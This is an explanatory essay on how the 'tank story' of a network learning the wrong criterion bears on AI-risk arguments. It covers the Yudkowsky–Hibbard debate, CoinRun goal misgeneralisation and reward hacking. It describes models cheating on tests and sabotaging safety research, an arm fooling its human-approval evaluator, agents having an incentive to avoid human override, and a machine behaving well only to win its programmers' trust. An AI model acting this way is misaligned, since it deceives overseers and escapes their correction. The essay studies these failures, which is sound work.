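Nobody can reliably find a learned criterion without a suspicion to test. Sorting heatmaps, generating many prompts and amplifying a hidden preference can all produce one, but each method misses some cases, so finding nothing is only moderately reassuring. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and an audit finds 58% of such faults and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing in a model, the probability that it has a fault falls from 10% to about 4.5%. If the audit detects only 22% of faults, as with AuditBench's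 hardest models, the probability falls only to about 8%.

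## What does the story support in arguments about AI risk?

How much an undetected fault matters depends on what the system can do. The network in the tank story can only mislabel photographs. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky used the story to warn about machines that would act on the world and be more intelligent than any person. Yudkowsky (2008) makes the same argument in a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Both texts criticise a proposal by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

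### Smiles as a measure of happiness

In the magazine column *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) considered how to make such machines safe. He rejected fixed rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are always ambiguous and a clever enough machine would look for loopholes. He wanted to give machines unconditional love for all humans instead. Engineers would first build "relatively simple machines" that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness from faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex machines, which would receive a positive reward when people were happy and a negative one when they weren't.

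Hibbard saw some of the dangers. He wrote that a machine that maximised average happiness might be rewarded for behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. He wanted machines to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children, and to have no interests of their own.

Yudkowsky objected that a classifier trained on human faces might also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. A superintelligent machine that got its rewards from that classifier might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. He told the tank story to show that more than one rule can fit the same examples. Nobody would have labelled a molecular smiley face during training, so a rule that accepts one would fit the data just as well as a rule that rejects it.

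In the essay he supports this with a count. A 256-by-256 black-and-white picture has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures. The number of ways to sort them into "yes" and "no" is 2 raised to that number. Each labelled example only halves the number of sortings that remain, so no feasible training set comes close to leaving just one, and something other than the examples must determine which rule a network learns.

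The count of possible sortings proves less than it seems to, because it applies equally to a network that has learned exactly what its makers wanted. Nearly all of those sortings are arbitrary lists of pictures that no training procedure would produce. The argument requires a wrong rule that training might favour, such as brightness in the tank story. Whether "anything shaped like a smile" is such a rule depends on the network and its data.

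Yudkowsky also explains why testing would not reveal the fault. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful enough to manufacture smiles in other ways, pursuing them no longer leads it to do what its makers intended. Its growing ability changes the conditions, as the weather did for the tank network.

At the end of the essay he makes a different objection. Even if the classifier accepted exactly the expressions that Hibbard would call smiles, the machine could wire people's faces into a permanent smile. The tank story has no bearing on this objection, because here the classifier works perfectly and the mistake is using smiles to stand for happiness.

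### Hibbard's reply

Yudkowsky had circulated a draft of the chapter in 2006, and Hibbard (2006) objected to it in a mailing-list message headed *Re: Two draft papers*. Hibbard wrote that he had never proposed using a neural network like the army's. He argued that a superintelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than people do, so a tiny smiley face would not fool it. He also said that in 2004 he had replaced his 2001 proposal with one in which the machine keeps learning what happiness is, guided by people's agreement.

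Yudkowsky (2006) answered the next day that the fault was a general problem with learning from labelled examples. He argued that even a network the size of a galaxy could have made the same mistake with the same photographs, and that the mistake looks stupid only to people who already know what the army wanted.

*Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) calls the scenario inconsistent because it needs a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky replied that any machine can easily tell two photographs apart, but that this doesn't determine how to classify them, because no photograph carries a tag that marks it as a good example. He imagined an army that wanted to detect the weather, used the same photographs and labels as in the tank story, and found that its network had learned to detect tanks.

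The bird experiments support Yudkowsky on this point, since those networks could recognise the birds but still relied heavily on the background. Hibbard's charge of inconsistency also doesn't fit well with his own 2001 proposal. In that design, engineers first build a simple machine as the recogniser and then keep it unchanged, so it could be crude even if the machine it rewards were highly intelligent.

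Hibbard's later proposal is harder to dismiss. In a further message under the same heading, he wrote that people broadly agree about what a human being is, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify humans as they do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. This would solve the problem of the smiley faces as long as people could still disagree with the machine. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky answers that the machine might mass-produce things that resemble people agreeing with it.

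In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a mistake, though not the one Yudkowsky had accused him of. He recognized that a machine rewarded for human satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, and he said this made the argument about smiley faces moot. This problem is close to Yudkowsky's point about permanent smiles, which concerns a badly chosen reward. Neither man needed the tank story to make his point.

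### The argument in seven steps

To get from a failed tank detector to a catastrophe, one needs something like the following premises.

1. A system that learns from examples can pass a held-out test while following a criterion its makers did not intend.
2. Its makers may fail to notice before they put it to use.
3. A system that learns to act can acquire an unintended goal in a similar way.
4. It can keep its abilities in new conditions and so pursue that goal competently.
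5. As it becomes more able, it encounters or creates conditions in which its goal and the intended one require different actions.
6. With enough ability, it does enormous harm by pursuing its own goal.
7. By then, people can no longer stop or correct it.

The table compares each premise with what happens in the tank story.

| Premise | In the tank story |
|---|---|
| 1. Wrong criterion passes the test | The network scores 100% by following the weather |
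| 2. Makers fail to notice | They hand the network over, but the Pentagon soon notices |
| 3. Wrong goal | The network has no goal and takes no actions |
| 4. Abilities survive | The network does no better than chance |
| 5. Greater ability changes the conditions | The weather changes, and the network's ability plays no part |
| 6. Enormous harm | The army loses some time and money |
| 7. No correction | The Pentagon sends the network back |

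The story illustrates the first premise and half of the second, but the documented medical cases are better evidence for both. It has no bearing on whether trained systems acquire goals, and arguments for premises 3 to 7 need other evidence. Its ending counts against the last premise, because an ordinary trial exposes the fault before the network does any damage.

### The coin at the end of the level

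The best-known evidence on goals comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and must reach a coin while dodging enemies and obstacles. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. The agents received a reward only for getting the coin. In the standard game the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go to the end of the level" earn the same rewards, just as "tank" and "cloudy" earned the same score.

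The researchers then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, often without getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its training was meant to teach. They suggest the end of the level was the easier goal to learn.

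*CoinRun* (2023) gives figures for a similar experiment. After 200 million time steps of training on 100,000 generated levels, an agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A player who runs to the right will often bump into the coin on the way, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50% of levels. The researchers thought the difference of 3.63 points might reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent ran past the coin and then jumped up and down at the end indefinitely.

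The baseline agent missed the coin in 44.5% of levels, and the trained agent's lead over it was only about 8% of that figure. An improved agent, designed to solve the problem, sometimes turned back for the coin and got it in 65.42% of levels. Its lead was about 22% of the baseline's misses, so most of the problem remained unsolved.

As a baseline, Langosco and colleagues counted how often an agent would capture an invisible coin, which it could not be trying to reach. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than the baseline predicted, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training. The agents may therefore have learned a little of the intended goal along with the wrong one. Similarly, the pneumonia network relied on which hospital a patient came from but could still rank patients within a single hospital.

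More varied training helped a great deal. The more often Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random during training, the more the agents pursued it. Rohin Shah (not the Shah who studied simplicity bias) and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). When they placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, the agent later found it anywhere in the level. This fairly small variation was enough for the agent to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

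These experiments support the premise that a system which learns to act can acquire an unintended goal and pursue it competently. The tank network did neither. But "goal" is a generous word for what the agent learned, because an agent with only a habit of running right and jumping over obstacles would behave in much the same way. If someone blocked the path through the level, something with a goal in the ordinary sense might look for another route, but an agent with only this habit would not.

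*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why the distinction matters for more capable systems. Some agents plan by using one learned model to predict the results of their actions and another to judge how good those results are. Bad predictions make the agent fail at what it attempts, and improving them helps. But if the judgement is wrong, better predictions only make the agent more effective at achieving the wrong result. Suppose an agent mistakes the end of the level for its goal and falls into a pit on 40 of 100 attempts. If training cuts the falls to 5, the agent will reach the wrong place 95 times instead of 60.

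One possible precaution is to make the agent stop when its situation looks unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies CoinRun agents that can ask an expert for help in such cases. With this approach, nobody has to guess beforehand what the agent has learned, but the agent must detect that something relevant has changed. An agent that has learned to ignore coins may not treat a coin in a new place as unusual.

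### Three faults that people often merge

The tank network had correct labels but confounded photographs. The CoinRun agent had correct rewards but learned a goal that had always coincided with the coin. A system can also go wrong because the reward itself is wrong. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* lists several examples, including a boat in a racing game that was rewarded for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle and hit targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

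One can tell these faults apart by applying the original labels or rewards to the system's behaviour in the new conditions.

| Fault | Example | Original measure applied to the failure | Would more varied training data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong criterion from confounded data | Tank network | Low score, since its answers are wrong | Yes, if tanks appear in all kinds of weather |
| Wrong goal from correct rewards | CoinRun agent | Low reward, since it misses the coin | Yes, if the coin moves |
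| Wrong reward | Racing boat | High reward, since it hits many targets | No, the reward has to change |

Learning the wrong criterion and learning the wrong goal have the same cause, a confound, and differ mainly in whether the system classifies or acts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification (training on an objective that does not express what people want) and notes that both can happen to the same system.

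Yudkowsky's smiley-face example combines two of the faults. The recogniser has a wrong criterion because its training pictures included only real faces. When engineers hard-wire it into a more powerful machine, its output becomes that machine's reward, so the reward is wrong too. The machine could pursue that reward exactly as it was trained to, with no misgeneralisation of its own. His example of permanent smiles involves only the wrong reward.

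A small experiment on Branwen's list has nearly the same structure as the case Yudkowsky and Hibbard were arguing about. A simulated robot arm had to reach a target. Its rewards came from a second network, which researchers had trained to predict how people would judge the arm's performance. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the target, so that it appeared to have reached it. The second network, trained to predict human approval, therefore rewarded something people did not want. The experiment is also a reason for caution about relying on agreement, as Hibbard later proposed, because people can approve of what they see and still be mistaken about what happened.

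### Do such errors correct themselves?

Besides doubting that the tank story is true, Branwen has three objections to using it in discussions of AI risk. One is that errors from biased data tend to be self-limiting, because a system in regular use that makes such errors also produces new examples that contradict what it has learned, and its makers can train the next version on those examples.

The CoinRun results support him. The agents learned the right goal when varied levels gave them evidence against the wrong one. The bird networks could likewise learn from a few birds on unusual backgrounds.

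But errors become useful examples only if someone finds them. Suppose the army had used the tank network on photographs spread evenly over the four combinations of tank and weather. Out of every 100 photographs, the network would flag the 50 cloudy ones as containing tanks. Interpreters would check only those, since the network is meant to save them from looking at the rest. They would find 25 photographs of forest with no tanks, correct the labels and send them back for training.

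The next network would have to learn that cloud alone is not enough. But nobody would have looked at the 25 tanks in sunshine, so the rules "a tank" and "a tank under cloud" would both fit every label the interpreters had supplied. The retrained network could raise no false alarms and still miss every tank in sunshine. To prevent this, the interpreters would have to check some photographs that the network had not flagged.

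Self-correction also depends on surviving the first errors. In his 2006 reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky wrote that a machine that is harmless while weak gets no correction about molecular smiley faces until it can make them, and that correction then comes too late. If abilities grow gradually, smaller failures should come first, and people can learn from them. Branwen's argument is sound for a tank detector or a game-playing agent, and how far it extends depends on how suddenly the dangerous abilities arrive.

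### Is a wrong reward worse?

Branwen worries more about systems that competently do the wrong thing, even with perfect data, than about systems that do the intended task badly because of sloppy data. Most faults in training make a system slower or less accurate. But when the reward is wrong, better training makes the system's behavior worse, and the change can be abrupt.

A simulated bicycle on his list shows how this works. It was rewarded for progress towards a goal but not penalised for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Suppose it gets one point for each metre of progress and starts 1,000 metres from the goal. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. Riding a circle 20 metres across, off to one side of the goal, brings it 20 metres nearer on each lap and then takes it away again without losing points, so 50 laps earn as much as arriving. A rider that falls over after three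 laps would never discover this, but a skilful one would keep circling until the experiment ended.

More data about bicycles would not correct that reward. Other systems on the list also satisfied their stated goals literally. A program playing Tetris learned to pause the game so that it never lost. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to vibrate against it, and a simulated gripper whose reward depended on the height of a block's bottom face learned to knock the block over. These are all examples of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated reward or test in a way its designers did not intend.

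Branwen says poorly chosen objectives are far more common than serious dataset bias, but he offers no count, and his examples are mostly games, simulations and anecdotes. More recent evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, which has reported reward hacking by some of the most capable recent language models.

Reward hacking is therefore no longer limited to simulations like the bicycle example. It also makes abilities harder to measure, because if a model passes some tests by cheating, its score depends on whether the evaluators count those passes as successes. Branwen expects the problem to grow as models become more capable, but checking this would require comparable figures for a series of models.

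In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheating worked. After the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated tests and sometimes tried to sabotage AI safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the other bad behaviour mostly disappeared.

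The rewards for cheating were the same either way. They taught the model to cheat, but what else it learned also depended on the instructions. Branwen treats a wrong reward as a separate and worse danger than a wrongly learned criterion. In this experiment the two were connected, because faulty rewards led to behaviour they had never directly encouraged. However, the researchers had supplied the documents about cheating, which made the model more likely to discover it.

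### Does the story make AI look feeble?

Branwen's remaining objection is that the story encourages complacency. He contrasts its comic failure with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to deceive a network. A network can work flawlessly under all normal conditions and still fail completely on one of these, for reasons as hard to understand as the network itself.

This is a reasonable worry about the ending of the story. After the Pentagon's trial, the network was clearly useless as a tank detector. But the CoinRun agent was still good at the game after the coin moved, and the programming model could still write programs. A person who expected every wrongly trained system to become useless would overlook one that was efficiently doing something else. The beginning of the story counters that expectation, because the network impresses competent people for the wrong reason.

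### The sceptics' case

Someone can accept all the experiments so far and still think catastrophe unlikely. An agent that runs past a coin harms nobody, and its makers can fix the problem by moving the coin during training. A system that has learned the wrong criterion is usually less useful, so customers complain and engineers repair it. The boat that went in circles had the wrong reward, but that doesn't show that any system will become able to do great harm or to prevent people from correcting it.

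The philosopher Colin Allen criticized the use of the story in a commentary on *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the version of the argument that Yudkowsky published in 2012. Allen said that retelling an apocryphal story he had first heard more than 25 years earlier "hardly enlightens". He argued that engineers build new systems by modifying old ones and repeatedly testing and refining them, whereas Yudkowsky asks readers to "flash forward" to a superhuman machine without explaining how it would be developed. In Allen's view, the risks could be quite different if the machine were developed from self-driving cars rather than military robots, or from systems that use explicit reasoning rather than trained networks.

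Allen also mentions Yudkowsky's own warning against the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy", the mistake of thinking that a powerful intelligence will do something just because it could. A sceptic can therefore argue that we shouldn't expect a superintelligent machine to cover the galaxy with smiley faces just because it could, unless its training is likely to produce that goal. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* discusses the same scenario under the heading "The Smiley Tiling Berserker" and criticises such arguments more generally for using a strange definition of intelligence.

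Yudkowsky's argument works with any goal that earns rewards during training and differs enough from what people want; the smiley faces are one example. The argument also depends on its last two premises, about enormous harm and the failure of correction, which rest on claims about power and incentives rather than training data.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to supply part of the missing argument. It argues that the possibility of human override is a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, because an agent can't achieve anything once people have stopped it. Goal misgeneralisation is a step in the argument, since even an agent whose intended goal is benign may have learned a different one, and it has an incentive to avoid being stopped whichever goal it learned. This reasoning makes sense for an agent that plans far enough ahead to take being stopped into account. It doesn't apply to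 the CoinRun agent, and an incentive alone doesn't give an agent the ability to act on it.

Yudkowsky had imagined a weak machine that behaves well because pleasing its programmers is its only way of getting smiles. A reader replied in a comment under *Magical Categories* that those few smiles would hardly matter to a machine that could expect to make vastly more later. Once it understood this, it would behave well mainly to trick the programmers into trusting it. The tank story leaves out this possibility. The Pentagon's trial exposed the tank network's failure because the network had no information about who was testing it, so its answers could not depend on that.
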